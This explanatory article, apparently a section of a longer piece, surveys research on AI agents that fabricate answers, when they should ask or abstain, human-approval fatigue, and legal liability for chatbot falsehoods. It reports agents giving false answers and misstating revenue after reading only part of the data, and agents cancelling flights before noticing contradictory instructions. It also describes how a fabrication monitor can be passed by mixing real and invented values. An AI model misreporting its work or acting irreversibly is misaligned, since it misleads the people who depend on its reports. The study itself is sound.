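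The tool's response mattered even more. With the original instructions, the model gave no false answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were false when the tool reported success with the value redacted. The tea shop's payment tool should therefore return an error if the settings file is empty, rather than "OK" with a blank account.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar weakness when a tool returned only part of the data and no error. The monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the instruction did not help. One agent added up half the rows in a file and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The monitor's code also rejects an answer as unsupported only if none of its main values appears in the tools' output, so an expense list with four real amounts and one invented amount could pass unless a separate check recalculated the total.

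The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with it. An early version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests restraint more fairly by also penalising agents that hold back too often. It has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because a required value is missing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which point an honest report of failure would come too late to help.

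### The cost of questions and approvals

In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), language agents turned written engineering briefs into instructions for design software. Letting them ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings but also produced 45 needless questions about complete briefs. Limiting questions to points the agent had marked as assumptions removed the needless ones, but it also lost three correct results because the agent did not ask about its own assumptions.

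Asking about a missing requirement helps only if the agent then uses the answer. In *PersonaCUABench*, when agents on information-finding tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases. They met 61% of the same requirements when given the original, complete requests. *AM-Bench* gives a more encouraging estimate, that clarifying an unclear goal would raise success by about 15 percentage points. When the goal was missing entirely, clarifying it took roughly 17,800 extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

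Agents can learn to judge better when to ask users for details. In *iPrefBench* (2026), even the best agent asked by default for only 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask, which did so for 85.6% of vague instructions in a different test. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

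Requiring human approval leaves the checking to a reviewer, who may stop reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

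Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found it insufficient to review everything at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The tea shop could require a person's approval only for messages that mention a payment account, and display the stored account beside the proposed one. Without that comparison, the reviewer would have to remember whether the shop used @office-tea or @officetea.

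The shop can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing them deliberately wrong proposals to see whether anyone notices. The software blocks these proposals before they can take effect. If reviewers approve most of the wrong accounts, the shop is relying on its agent much more than you would expect from its rules.

### Who answers for what an agent makes up?

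In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for a false statement by its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

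The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a shop's agent. If the agent gave a customer the wrong account details and the customer paid into that account, the shop would struggle to make them pay again.

California has since barred a similar defence by law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. That may be hard for a stranger whose phone number an agent gives out, because a few unwanted calls rarely cause a loss that can be measured in money.
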